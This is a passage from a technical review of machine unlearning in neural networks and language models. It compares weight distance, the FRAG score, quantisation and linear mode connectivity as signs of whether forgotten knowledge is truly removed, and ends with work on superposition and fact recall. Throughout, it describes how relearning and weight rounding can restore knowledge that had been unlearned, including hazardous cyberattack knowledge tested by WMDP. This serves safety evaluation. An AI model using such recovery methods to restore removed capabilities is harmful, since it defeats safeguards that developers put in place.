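| Weight Distortion | 1 | 43.5% | 61.1% | 90.1% |
| Weight Distortion | 100 | 45.8% | 58.6% | 89.6% |

Weight Distortion gained most of its resistance to relearning in one pass, so it takes far less compute than retraining. But it lowered test accuracy by three or four percentage points, and accuracy on the forgotten images still rose to about ten points above the retrained network's. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which the methods that best resisted relearning had the lowest test accuracy.

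Both new methods disturb the whole network without using the forget set, then repair it by training on the retained images. Whatever the retained images don't support tends to disappear. This is closer to partial retraining than to the updates most unlearning methods make. The results are good evidence that a network keeps less of what it learned when more of its old weights are destroyed, but they don't show whether a small update in the right direction would have worked just as well.

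In the closest thing to a controlled comparison, Siddiqui and colleagues applied a second method to networks already treated with SCRUB or Circuit Breakers. Adding Weight Dist Reg made the networks substantially more resistant, but adding TAR, a method designed to protect language models against tampering, did not help.

It is unclear how well this extends to larger networks. Siddiqui and colleagues also tried ResNet-34, which has about 21 million weights, without adjusting any settings. They describe Weight Dist Reg as susceptible to relearning in one passage about that test and highly robust in another, so the test doesn't settle the question. Even ResNet-34 has only about a sixtieth as many weights as a small language model.

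### Distances in language models

*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) measured the distances for language models. Most of its experiments use TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented people. Because the people don't exist, a developer first fine-tunes a model on their profiles and then tries to make it forget some of them. Chen and colleagues did this with Llama models of about one and three billion weights, targeting 1%, 5% or 10% of the profiles.

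Extraction strength measures what remained after unlearning by how much of an answer the model must see before it can complete the rest word for word. The score is near 1 if the model needs almost none of the answer and near 0 if it needs almost all of it. The table shows the weight distance after unlearning and how much extraction strength rose after one further pass through the forget and retain sets together, averaged over the three sizes of forget set.

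| Method | Distance, 1B | Recovery, 1B | Distance, 3B | Recovery, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.57 | 0.318 | 0.94 | 0.358 |
| NPO | 0.75 | 0.205 | 1.51 | 0.198 |
| RMU | 0.77 | 0.637 | 1.49 | 0.700 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.88 | 0.315 | 1.36 | 0.376 |
| Selective Pruning | 120.6 | 0.113 | 191.9 | 0.257 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning | 111.5 | 0.049 | 182.2 | 0.079 |

The first four methods are ordinary fine-tuning, and they support premise 1. The smaller model has about 1.24 billion weights. If a distance of 0.875 were spread evenly over them, each would move by

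$$\frac{0.875}{\sqrt{1.24 \times 10^9}} \approx 0.000025$$

The noise in Weight Distortion is about 800 times larger per weight. The last two methods in the table set selected weights to zero instead of training the model, so each selected weight moves by its entire value.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned counterfactual models on TOFU without the forget set. These models were at distances of 2.8 to 3.3 from the original for the smaller Llama and 4.8 to 5.3 for the larger. These distances are greater than those for any of the gradient methods, but still only about 0.00008 per weight in the smaller model. Because the profiles are fictional, the counterfactual models contain no information about those in the forget set beyond what the other profiles reveal.

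A model fine-tuned on a set of facts and one fine-tuned without them end up a short distance apart, because both start from the same pretrained weights and train only briefly afterwards. A small update could therefore, in principle, erase facts learned in fine-tuning. This argument doesn't extend to facts learned in pretraining, because two full pretraining runs have much more time to diverge.

### Which weights move

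The recovery figures for the smaller model fit Siddiqui and colleagues' hypothesis, since the two pruning methods moved the weights furthest and the least forgotten material came back after them. The figures for the larger model fit less well. NPO and RMU moved the weights almost the same distance, but extraction strength rose by 0.198 after NPO and by 0.700 after RMU. Selective Pruning moved the weights 127 times as far as NPO, yet more of the forgotten material came back than after NPO.

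Random noise can move a model's weights a long way without making it forget much. Chen and colleagues added noise of length 404 to Qwen2.5-14B, which has about 14 billion weights. Its accuracy on WMDP-cyber, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for cyberattacks, fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%. Siddiqui and colleagues' noise may have worked in their networks because it was larger for each weight and they followed it with training on retained images.

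Chen and colleagues argue that resistance depends on which weights an update changes. They propose a score, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), that needs no relearning test. For a weight W_ij, which connects input j of a layer to output i, they define its importance to the forget set and to the retain set as

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r + \epsilon}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f + \epsilon}$$

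Here x_j^f and x_j^r measure how active input j is on forget-set and retain-set text, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If D is the list of squared weight changes, then

$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D)$$

A high score means that the update is concentrated on weights that matter more for the forget set.

Suppose a layer has two weights, each of size 1. The first weight's input has activity 4 on forget-set text and 1 on retain-set text, and the second's has activity 1 on forget-set text and 4 on retain-set text. Then F is (4, 0.25) and R is (0.25, 4). An update that changes only the first weight has a FRAG score of about 0.94, and one that changes both equally has a score of zero. Making either update a thousand times larger moves the weights a thousand times as far but doesn't change its FRAG score.

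Such a score should predict relearning because the gradient for W_ij contains the activity of input j as a factor. If an input is inactive on retain-set text, training on that text cannot change its weights, so any edit to them will survive. The argument is weaker if the further training includes forget-set text, which activates the input again. Chen and colleagues therefore tested FRAG with both kinds of data.

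Chen and colleagues compared the two predictors using rank correlation, which would be −1 if a higher score always meant less recovery and 0 if the rankings were unrelated. Across 30 models that still worked reasonably well, the correlation with recovery was −0.36 for distance and −0.78 for FRAG. They then left out their own pruning method, since FRAG is built on the same principle and might favour it. The correlation for distance weakened to −0.10, making it nearly useless as a predictor, while FRAG's was −0.74.

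The paper's appendix lists the distance, FRAG score and recovery for each model. The listed distances reproduce the reported correlations, but the listed FRAG scores do not. Without the pruning method, the FRAG scores give correlations between −0.2 and −0.4 for both sizes of Llama, depending on how one breaks ties between rounded scores, while the paper reports −0.85 for the smaller model and −0.71 for the larger. FRAG clearly separates pruning from fine-tuning, but so does distance. Among the four gradient methods, RMU has the highest average FRAG score at both sizes and recovers the most, although a higher score should predict less recovery. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG distinguishes gradient methods only coarsely.

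The score also depends on how one defines importance. Chen and colleagues replaced their measure with the Fisher information, a common estimate of how sensitive a model's predictions are to each weight. On the smaller Llama, the correlation changed from −0.92 to +0.57, so a higher score went with more recovery instead of less.

### Pruning the weights that matter

The better evidence for their argument comes from Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), the last method in the table. Within each row of a weight matrix, FRP ranks every weight by F, by R and by its size, and gives it the score

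$$S_{ij} = \text{rank}(F_{ij}) - \beta\,\text{rank}(R_{ij}) + \lambda\,\text{rank}(|W_{ij}|)$$

It then sets the highest-scoring weights to zero, usually 3% of those in the feed-forward layers. The coefficient β controls how strongly it avoids weights that matter for the retain set, and λ makes it favour larger weights, so that removing them has some effect.

FRP and Selective Pruning both set weights to zero, so Chen and colleagues could compare them at nearly the same distance. On the smaller Llama, Selective Pruning moved the weights by 120.1, and extraction strength rose by 0.144 after further training. FRP moved them by 122.8, and extraction strength rose by 0.049, a difference that distance can't explain. FRP also damaged the model more. Its utility score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines nine measures of performance on material the model should keep, was 0.366, against 0.499 for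 Selective Pruning. Lower utility doesn't fully explain FRP's resistance to further training, however, because in a separate comparison at similar utility, extraction strength rose between 1.9 and 4.9 times as much after RMU as after FRP.

FRP still reduces utility substantially. With β at zero, average utility on the smaller Llama was 0.384, compared with 0.596 for the counterfactual models. Increasing β to 0.15 raised utility to 0.494 but also allowed more recovery.

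After ten further passes through the forget and retain sets, the extraction strength of a pruned FRP model rose from 0.062 to 0.752. A counterfactual model, which was learning the forgotten profiles for the first time, went from 0.060 to 0.365. The FRP model learned them faster, so its weights must still have held some of the information. Yet it was 34 times as far from the original model as the counterfactual model was, so a large distance is not a reliable sign of removal.

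All of those facts came from fine-tuning, but the original argument is about knowledge from pretraining, which WMDP-cyber tests. On Qwen2.5-14B, RMU lowered accuracy from 58.3% to 47.9%, and one pass of training on retain-set text raised it to 55.2%. FRP lowered accuracy to 42.9%, and it was 41.7% after the same training. Guessing would give 25%, so a good deal of the knowledge was still accessible even before relearning. FRP also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, from 78.8% to 66.8%.

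This test used only retain-set text. FRP should do best on such text, because the inputs to the weights it changes are relatively small there. Chen and colleagues did not report the harder test, which includes forget-set text, for pretrained knowledge.

One of the models that Chen and colleagues left out of their ranking was Qwen2.5-14B trained with gradient difference. Its weights moved by 507, or about 0.004 per weight, so fine-tuning does not always make small updates. Accuracy on WMDP-cyber fell to 24.5% and was still only 27.5% after training on retain-set text. Chen and colleagues classify this model as degenerate, although its MMLU score of 72.6% was higher than FRP's. It had the largest distance in that comparison and the lowest FRAG score, which, taken at face value, supports the distance hypothesis and counts against FRAG. But accuracy at the level of guessing can also come from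 a model that no longer responds properly to this kind of question, so a low score doesn't establish removal.

### Distance by layer

A single distance also doesn't show where in the network the weights changed. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) measured the distance separately for each transformer block, one of the repeated units that make up a language model. Their method, REPO, is meant to stop a model producing toxic text. It trains a small classifier to tell toxic from harmless text using the last block's activations, while training the language model so that the classifier can't tell them apart. A second objective keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to the original ones.

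Sepahvand and colleagues compared REPO with NPO and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response over another. All three changed the later blocks more than the earlier ones. REPO's changes were substantially larger, especially from the middle of the network to the end, and it also resisted relearning better. The original GPT-2 Medium, an older OpenAI model, had an average toxicity score of 0.513. After unlearning, fine-tuning on ten toxic examples raised the score from 0.206 to 0.294 with REPO, from 0.224 to 0.357 with DPO and from 0.230 to 0.377 with NPO.

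Sepahvand and colleagues point out that this agrees with the distance hypothesis, but the support is weak because REPO has a different training objective from the other methods. They also ran REPO at learning rates two to ten times higher than those for DPO and NPO, which would tend to increase the distance whatever the objective.

Another of their measurements suggests that direction matters. The weights going into and out of the neurons most closely associated with toxicity had barely changed direction, but the activations of those neurons had changed much more, especially under REPO compared with DPO or NPO. So a slight change in the weights can have a large effect on what the network computes. Like Ji and colleagues' experiments, though, this one concerns a broad habit rather than particular facts.

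### Why rounding might restore a fact

If unlearning barely moves the weights, rounding them might undo it. Developers often round a model's weights to save memory, which is called quantisation. With 4 bits per weight, each weight can take only 16 values. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that quantisation can bring back knowledge a language model had seemed to forget, without any further training. The paper explained that unlearning changes the weights so little that many of them round to the same value as before. It therefore suggested unlearning with a higher learning rate, to move the weights further from the originals.

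In Chen and colleagues' experiments, unlearning changed the weights of the smaller Llama by an average of 0.000025. Suppose those weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and rounding divides that range into 16 equal steps. Each step is then 0.0125 wide, about 500 times the average change. If the weights are spread evenly between the rounding points, only about one in 500 will round to a different value than it would have in the original model.

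This makes recovery plausible but doesn't guarantee it. A weight that rounds differently jumps by a whole step, 500 times as far as unlearning moved it, so the update keeps its original size when averaged over many weights. Rounding replaces a tiny change to every weight with a large change to a few of them, which adds noise, and coarser rounding adds more. Whether the model recovers the fact depends on whether that noise is large enough to mask the effect of the update.

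The experimental results are mixed in a way that fits this account. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) tested NPO on MUSE Books, a benchmark in which the developer first fine-tunes a model on the books it must later forget. After unlearning, the model scored 2.10 on questions about those books at full precision, 2.12 at 8 bits and 30.30 at 4 bits. With the same assumed range of weights, an 8-bit step would be about 0.0008, or about 30 times the average change in Llama. If closeness to the original weights were enough by itself, 8-bit rounding should also have restored much of the knowledge.

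On the same benchmark, RMU's score on the forgotten books fell instead, from 24.44 to 8.16, when the weights were rounded to 4 bits. But its score on the books it was meant to retain also fell, from 59.55 to 25.84. The rounding had damaged the model, so the lower score on the forgotten books is not evidence of better unlearning.

Fan and colleagues found that rounding the weights didn't restore hazardous knowledge from pretraining. They tested an 8-billion-weight Llama model on questions from WMDP, the benchmark that includes the cyberattack questions. After NPO, accuracy was 28% at full precision, 8 bits and 4 bits. After RMU, it was 27% at full precision and 26% at 4 bits. Rounding didn't restore the knowledge in Qwen2.5-14B either. Fan and colleagues didn't report how far unlearning had moved the weights in these models, so it isn't clear whether the updates were larger than on MUSE Books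 or whether pretrained knowledge responds differently to rounding.

Siddiqui and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in their image classifiers. Accuracy on the forgotten images stayed the same as they reduced the number of bits per weight, until the networks stopped working at around 8 bits. The researchers suggest that language models are more vulnerable because they have many more weights, so each one needs to change only slightly during unlearning. But although the SCRUB and Circuit Breakers networks withstood rounding, networks of the same kind recovered nearly all the forgotten labels after training on retained images. A model can therefore pass the rounding test with the forgotten information still in its weights.

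## What linear mode connectivity shows and does not show

Weight distance measures how far unlearning moved a model, but not the loss at the weights between the pretrained and unlearned models. The straight-line test measures that loss, and premise 2 of the argument, that the unlearned model stays in the pretrained basin, depends on it.

### Measuring the barrier

Let θ₀ be the original weights and θᵤ the unlearned weights. The line between them is

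$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_u, \qquad 0 \leq \alpha \leq 1$$

At α = 0 this gives the original model, at α = 1 the unlearned model, and at α = 0.5 a model whose every weight is the average of the two. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on the line exceeds the interpolated losses of the endpoints:

$$B = \max_{\alpha}\Big[L(\theta(\alpha)) - (1-\alpha)\,L(\theta_0) - \alpha\,L(\theta_u)\Big]$$

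Two models are linearly connected if B is close to zero. In this made-up example, they are not:

| α | Retain loss | Interpolated endpoint loss | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.175 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.175 | 0.275 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

The barrier is 0.45. Some definitions, including the one in *Model Merging* (2026), instead subtract the plain average of the two endpoint losses at every point. That also gives 0.45 here, but if the loss rose in a straight line from 0.10 to 0.20, the plain average would give a barrier of 0.05, while the formula above would give zero. The formula above suits unlearning better because an unlearned model often does slightly worse than the original on the retain set.

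The test for premise 2 has to use retain data. If unlearning changed the model's answers at all, the forget-set loss must change along the line, and the "barrier" then depends on where the change happens. Suppose the forget-set loss is 0.1 for the original model and 4.1 for the unlearned one, so the interpolated value halfway is 2.1. If the measured loss there is 3.6, the formula gives a barrier of at least 1.5, but only because most of the forgetting happened in the first half of the line. If the loss stays near 0.1 until just before the end, the formula gives a barrier of zero.

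The path also has to be straight. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) derives from earlier theorems that in a large enough network, a continuous low-loss path joins any two good solutions, even if they work in completely different ways. If any low-loss path counted, nearly all well-trained networks would share one basin and premise 2 would be trivial. For this reason, *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) requires a basin to be convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

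### When models share a basin

*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard version of the test. They trained pairs of image classifiers from the same random starting weights on the same images, but in different random orders. Only the smallest networks were connected. For the others, the error along the line between the two networks rose to the level of guessing. Frankle and colleagues then trained a single network for a while, copied it, and finished training the copies separately. Copies of ResNet-20 that split after 3% of training on CIFAR-10 were connected, meaning that the error rose by less than two percentage points along the line. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the split had to come after 20% of training. In the CIFAR-10 networks, giving each copy a full-length training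 run after the split made no difference, so having less time to diverge does not alone explain why the copies were connected.

Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network share far more than 20% of their training, and Neyshabur and colleagues found that they usually share a basin too. When they fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet twice on a new task, such as recognising sketches or diagnosing chest X-rays, there was no barrier between the two resulting networks. Networks trained from scratch on the same tasks had a barrier between them, even when they started from the same random weights. Distance does not fully explain the difference, since the two networks fine-tuned on sketches were 219 apart with no barrier, while two trained from scratch on X-rays were 255 apart with one.

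Text classifiers were less uniform. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied copies of BERT, an older Google language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the data and the random starting weights of the final layer, yet they fell into two groups, with barriers between the groups but not within them. Models in one group relied on shared words, which would lead them to infer "the dog was scared by the cat" from "the dog scared the cat". Models in the other group paid more attention to sentence structure. With further training, models near the middle of a group became more firmly separated from the other group. So fine-tuned copies of a language model don't always end in the same basin, and premise 2 needs checking case by case.

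Juneja and colleagues' two groups fit a conjecture by Lubana and colleagues that two good solutions must use different mechanisms if they are not linearly connected, even after allowing for reordered neurons. Lubana and colleagues use "mechanism" to mean the input features a network depends on. They trained image classifiers on pictures containing a small box whose position indicated the correct label, then fine-tuned them on pictures without the box. At low and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned networks usually stayed connected to the originals and still depended on the box. At a high learning rate, a barrier appeared between the fine-tuned networks and the originals, and the fine-tuned networks ignored the box.

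After ordinary fine-tuning, the network still relied heavily on the box. When Lubana and colleagues kept the box in place but swapped the picture behind it, the fine-tuned network still gave the answer the box indicated 83.4% of the time. When they kept the picture and moved the box at random, the network recognised the picture only 23.6% of the time. This closely resembles suppression, since fine-tuning had taught the network to work without the box but had not removed its dependence on it.

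### What a missing barrier implies

These results do not show that the old knowledge survives whenever there is no barrier. The conjecture is that models separated by a barrier use different mechanisms. Premise 2 requires the converse, that connected models share their mechanisms, which Lubana and colleagues do not claim. They note that any two solutions of a linear system are connected whatever mechanisms they use, although they describe such exceptions as mainly theoretical. They proved the conjecture only for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data.

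The toy memory from the theory section is one of these exceptions. The update that erases the fact stored under key k traces the line

$$W(\alpha) = W - \alpha\,(Wk)\,k^\top$$

If the keys are orthogonal, every other key returns the same answer at every α, so the retain loss never changes and the barrier is zero, even though the matrix at α = 1 contains no trace of the fact. In any model with a convex loss, such as logistic regression, the original and counterfactual models are also always connected, because a convex function never rises above the straight line between two of its points. A missing barrier alone therefore cannot prove that the fact is still there. In deep networks it might still be a useful warning, if connected models usually kept the fact.

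### Basins in large language models

The best evidence on whether large language models have basins comes from *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025). They added random noise to the weights of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with seven or eight billion parameters and measured their scores on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. The scores barely changed until the noise reached a certain level, then collapsed. This flat region was larger in larger models, and in a Qwen model with half a billion parameters the scores declined smoothly instead.

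The flat region is wide compared with a typical unlearning update. Chen, Wei and colleagues estimate with 99% confidence that adding noise of 0.01 per weight to the seven-billion-weight Qwen model does not change the model's safety score in over 90% of random directions. This noise level is about 400 times the average change per weight that gradient-based unlearning made in the one-billion-weight Llama of the previous section.

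But unlearning updates are not random. Chen, Wei and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction and found that a very short step along it destroyed all the capabilities they measured. Fine-tuning fell between random directions and this worst case. After ten training steps on harmful requests, they followed the direction in which the weights had moved and found that the safety score collapsed quickly while mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up. A model can therefore leave the basin for one ability and stay in the basins for others. A successful unlearning update would do the same, and the retain loss would show no barrier.

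Chen, Wei and colleagues saw these basins in tests that mark each answer right or wrong. When they measured the probability the model assigned to the right answer, it changed smoothly. Within a basin, the model may lose confidence without changing its answers, so accuracy can be flat where the loss is already rising.

### The barrier around a retrained network

Siddiqui and colleagues applied the test to unlearning in their ResNet-18 classifiers, using accuracy rather than loss. Accuracy fell sharply on the line between the original network and the one retrained without the forget set. It also fell on the lines from the original to the networks unlearned with catastrophic forgetting and L1 Sparse, the two older methods that partly resisted relearning. SCRUB, whose forgotten labels came back almost completely, showed no such drop. These results suggest that a barrier, meaning a drop in accuracy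 along the line, is a sign of removal.

The barrier around the retrained network could, however, come simply from training again from the beginning. Siddiqui and colleagues retrained from the original random starting weights, and Frankle and colleagues found that two runs from the same starting weights usually end up disconnected even when they use the same data. A network retrained on all 50,000 images, including the forget set, would probably have a barrier as well. Siddiqui and colleagues do not report this control, and without it the barrier can't be attributed to the 500 missing images. The control would be worth running because Frankle and colleagues used different training settings and did not test ResNet-18.

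Siddiqui and colleagues also created a barrier deliberately, but this was not enough to remove the information. They adapted connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT), which Lubana and colleagues designed to change a network's mechanisms. The adapted version trains the network to do well on the retain set while raising the loss on both retained and forgotten images at the midpoint between its weights and the original ones. It produced a larger barrier than the other methods but moved the weights relatively little. Applying CBFT to networks already treated with SCRUB or Circuit Breakers made them more resistant to relearning, but CBFT consistently resisted relearning less well than Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg.

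Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that CBFT is weaker because it acts on the network's outputs and only indirectly on its weights. Another possible reason is that their version, as they describe it, leaves out one of the original method's two terms. Lubana and colleagues included this term to make the network's internal representations similar for pictures with and without the box. The barrier pushes the network towards some other mechanism, and the second term selects one that ignores the box. With the barrier alone, the mechanism that changes could have nothing to do with the forget set. Lubana and colleagues found that both terms were important. With both, the share of answers that followed the box after they swapped the picture fell from 83.4% to 8.75%, about what guessing would give with ten classes.

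A developer could create a large barrier without unlearning anything by reordering the model's neurons. Reordering changes no output, but averaging the original weights with the reordered ones mixes unrelated neurons and usually ruins the resulting model.

### Paths between unlearned language models

*Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (Cheng and Amiri, 2026) is the broadest study of connectivity in unlearning. Cheng and Amiri tested gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO (a variant of NPO) and RMU on the language-model benchmarks TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, and other methods on three classification tasks. In most of their experiments, they applied unlearning twice to the same original model, each time starting from the original, and examined the path between the two unlearned models rather than the path back to the original.

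For such a pair, forget data does belong in the test. Both endpoints should have forgotten the material, so the knowledge should not come back in between. Cheng and Amiri therefore require the retain loss to stay below the interpolated endpoint values and the forget-set loss to stay above them. They tried both straight lines and curves trained to keep the losses in the right range, and evaluated 16 models along each path. Their summary figure is the worst rise in the forget-set scores above the worse of the two endpoints, averaged over several measures:

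| Size of forget set | 1 billion weights | 3 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.1 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| 5% | 8.2 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 1.7 | 0.0 |

The paths are smoother for larger models and larger forget sets, but Cheng and Amiri add that the unlearning was also worse in those cases. If two models have barely forgotten anything, little can change along the path between them, so a barrier of 0.0 can mean that both models forgot successfully or that both failed in the same way.

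The training procedure also mattered. The worst rise was 3.0 when the two unlearning runs differed only in their random seed, 8.8 when only one run presented the examples in a planned order, and 8.1 when only one used an optimiser that takes the curvature of the loss into account. Cheng and Amiri conclude that these choices can lead unlearning to different basins. But the figures come from forget-set scores, so they do not show that either model left the basin of the retain loss.

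Models connected by a smooth path on both the forget and retain data can still differ in how much evidence of the forget set they contain. After unlearning with RMU on MUSE News, the scores for forgetting and retention hardly changed along the path, but a measure of privacy leakage, for which zero is ideal, ranged from −100 to +100.

Cheng and Amiri also used MUSE to test models along the line from the original model to the unlearned one. The model changed little over much of the line and then forgot quickly. It stopped reproducing passages word for word earlier than it stopped answering questions about them. They describe this as suppression first and deeper forgetting later. But the points on the line are averages of the two models, not stages of training, and both scores measure what the model writes, so the later drop could be a stronger form of suppression.

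Cheng and Amiri's comparison with retraining bears most directly on premise 2. On TOFU, they tested points along the straight line in weight space between a counterfactual model, which never saw the forget set, and an unlearned one. Performance on the retain data stayed relatively stable for every method except gradient ascent, but forget-set scores stayed stable only with NPO. They conclude that most methods work by different mechanisms from retraining. This conclusion relies on Lubana and colleagues' conjecture, which is about models that both minimise the loss on the data in question. An unlearned model does not minimise the forget-set loss, so the conjecture does not strictly apply. The results still show that the two models can be connected on retain data.

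The exception for NPO fits the relearning results of Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, in which NPO allowed the least recovery of the four gradient methods on TOFU. This is only one method on one benchmark, but it suggests that connection to the counterfactual model on forget data might be a better sign of removal than a barrier between the unlearned model and the original. Checking for that connection requires a counterfactual model, which is rarely available for knowledge from pretraining.

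Cheng and Amiri also averaged several models along a path between two unlearned ones. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, the averaged model resisted further training on general Wikipedia text much better than a model unlearned with NPO alone. The path was smooth, so crossing a barrier does not seem necessary for better resistance. Averaging also lowered accuracy on WMDP from 24.1% to 21.5%, but both are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the difference is not evidence of deeper forgetting.

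*Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* (Shi and Wang, 2026) uses mode connectivity as an unlearning method for image classifiers. Shi and Wang train a curve from the original network to an unlearned one so that models along it have a low loss on retained images and a high loss on forgotten ones, then choose a model from the curve. A model's place on a path with low loss on retained images cannot show how much it has forgotten, because one end of that path is the original network, which has forgotten nothing. To decide when a network has forgotten enough, the automatic version of the method compares its accuracy on the forget set with the original network's accuracy on unseen images, but a network could also meet that target by suppressing what it learned without erasing it.

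### A connected model that never saw the fact

The argument works only if a model that stays in the basin also keeps the fact. For deep networks, Frankle and colleagues' results suggest a way to test this. Suppose that an unguessable fact first appears in the last tenth of a model's pretraining. Take the checkpoint saved just before that point and train two copies to the end, one on the original data and the other on the same data without the fact. The second copy is a counterfactual model, so it holds no information about the fact. The copies share nine tenths of their training, far more than the image classifiers needed to end up connected, so they would probably be connected too. If they are, the original's basin contains a model without the fact, and premise 2 cannot guarantee that the fact survives unlearning.

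This is an inference from Frankle and colleagues' results. They did not test it, because their copies all saw the same images, with only the order and the random distortions changed. They cite an earlier experiment in which small networks that started from the same weights were linearly connected after training on entirely different handwritten digits. Juneja and colleagues' text classifiers are evidence against the inference, because they shared all of their pretraining and still ended up in different basins. The inference also applies only to facts that appear late in pretraining. For a fact that appears throughout, the two copies would have to split near the beginning, when Frankle and colleagues' larger networks were not yet stable. Some other model without the fact might still lie in the basin, but this argument doesn't show that one does.

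To check the inference, a developer could add invented facts to the last part of a pretraining run and train three copies from the checkpoint just before that part. Two copies would be trained on data containing the facts, in different orders, and the third on the same data without them. The developer would compare the retain-loss barrier between the first two copies with the barrier between one of them and the third. A relearning test would confirm that the third copy learns the facts no faster than any model trained on them for the first time. If both barriers were near zero, linear connectivity could not distinguish a model that has the facts from one that never did. If a barrier appeared only when one copy lacked the facts, staying in the basin would be evidence that a fact had survived. Repeating the experiment from earlier checkpoints would show how much training two models must share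 before they end up connected.

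## Where facts are stored and what unlearning leaves inside the model

Weight distance and loss barriers treat a network as a single point in weight space, so they cannot show where in the network a fact is stored or how many copies of it exist. Premise 3, about redundancy and superposition, depends on both. Researchers have tested parts of this premise by training toy networks small enough to understand, disabling parts of language models, and looking inside models after unlearning.

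### Five features in two dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. A feature is a property of the input, such as a dog's snout in a photograph, and the network represents it as a direction in its activation space. The features differed in importance, and the researchers varied their sparsity, meaning how often a feature is absent. The network's last step was a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

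When the features were usually present, the network stored only the two most important of the five, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

The pentagon works only because the features are rarely active together. Suppose the five directions have length 1, neighbours are 72° apart, and the network reads a feature by taking the dot product of its direction with the activations. If one feature is active at strength 1, it reads as 1, its two neighbours read as 0.31, and the other two read as −0.81, which the ReLU turns into zero. The 0.31s are interference, which the network can tolerate or filter. But if two features that aren't neighbours are active at once, each reads as only 0.19, while the absent feature between them reads as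 0.62. Larger networks have more room because, although a space of n dimensions holds only n directions at exact right angles, the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n.

Each feature in the pentagon has a single direction, so superposition does not create spare copies. But deleting a feature's direction from the activations damages the other four features by leaving them on a single line, where the network can no longer distinguish some of them. Setting the two weights that write the feature into the activations to zero removes it and leaves the other four unchanged. This works because each feature in the toy network has its own input. In a language model, the inputs to a layer are probably mixtures of features themselves, so few weights would belong to one feature alone. As with the linear memory in the theory section, the difficulty is finding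 the right edit.

Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy models. In later toy models with 1,000 features, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that changing the weight decay changed the degree of superposition. More frequent features tended to be better represented, and most features were represented either almost fully or hardly at all. If language models behave the same way, how far a fact shares its weights with others will depend on how common the fact is and how the developer trained the model.

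### How a transformer recalls a fact

Each layer of a transformer has two parts. The attention sublayer moves information between positions in the text, and the feed-forward sublayer, or MLP, processes each position separately. Both add their output to a running sum called the residual stream:

$$x^{\ell} = x^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}$$

Here x^ℓ is the hidden state at one position after layer ℓ, and a^ℓ and m^ℓ are the outputs of that layer's attention and MLP.

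*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) describes how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". The paper identifies three steps, based on about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly. First, the early MLPs add information about the subject at its last token, "Music". Then information about the relation, "is owned by", moves to the last position in the prompt. Finally, attention in the upper layers uses the relation information to extract the answer, "Apple", from the subject's hidden state.

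To see what the subject's hidden state contained, researchers converted it into a ranking of vocabulary tokens and checked the top 50 against Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share of top tokens that appeared in the paragraphs rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For the average of the subject's token embeddings, before the first layer, the share was only 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J, so the layers added most of these associations.

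They located the other two steps by blocking the last position's attention to parts of the prompt across nine consecutive layers in GPT-2 or five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers.

Many of the attention heads that extract the answer also store links between subjects and attributes in their own weights. The connection between Beats Music and Apple may therefore be stored in both the early MLPs and the upper attention heads, though neither would be redundant if recall needs both.

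Earlier work located factual knowledge mainly in the middle MLPs, while Geva and colleagues emphasise the early MLPs and attention. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs are important in GPT-type models but finds that Qwen-based models rely more on attention. Findings about where one transformer stores its facts may therefore be wrong for another.

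### Looking for spare copies

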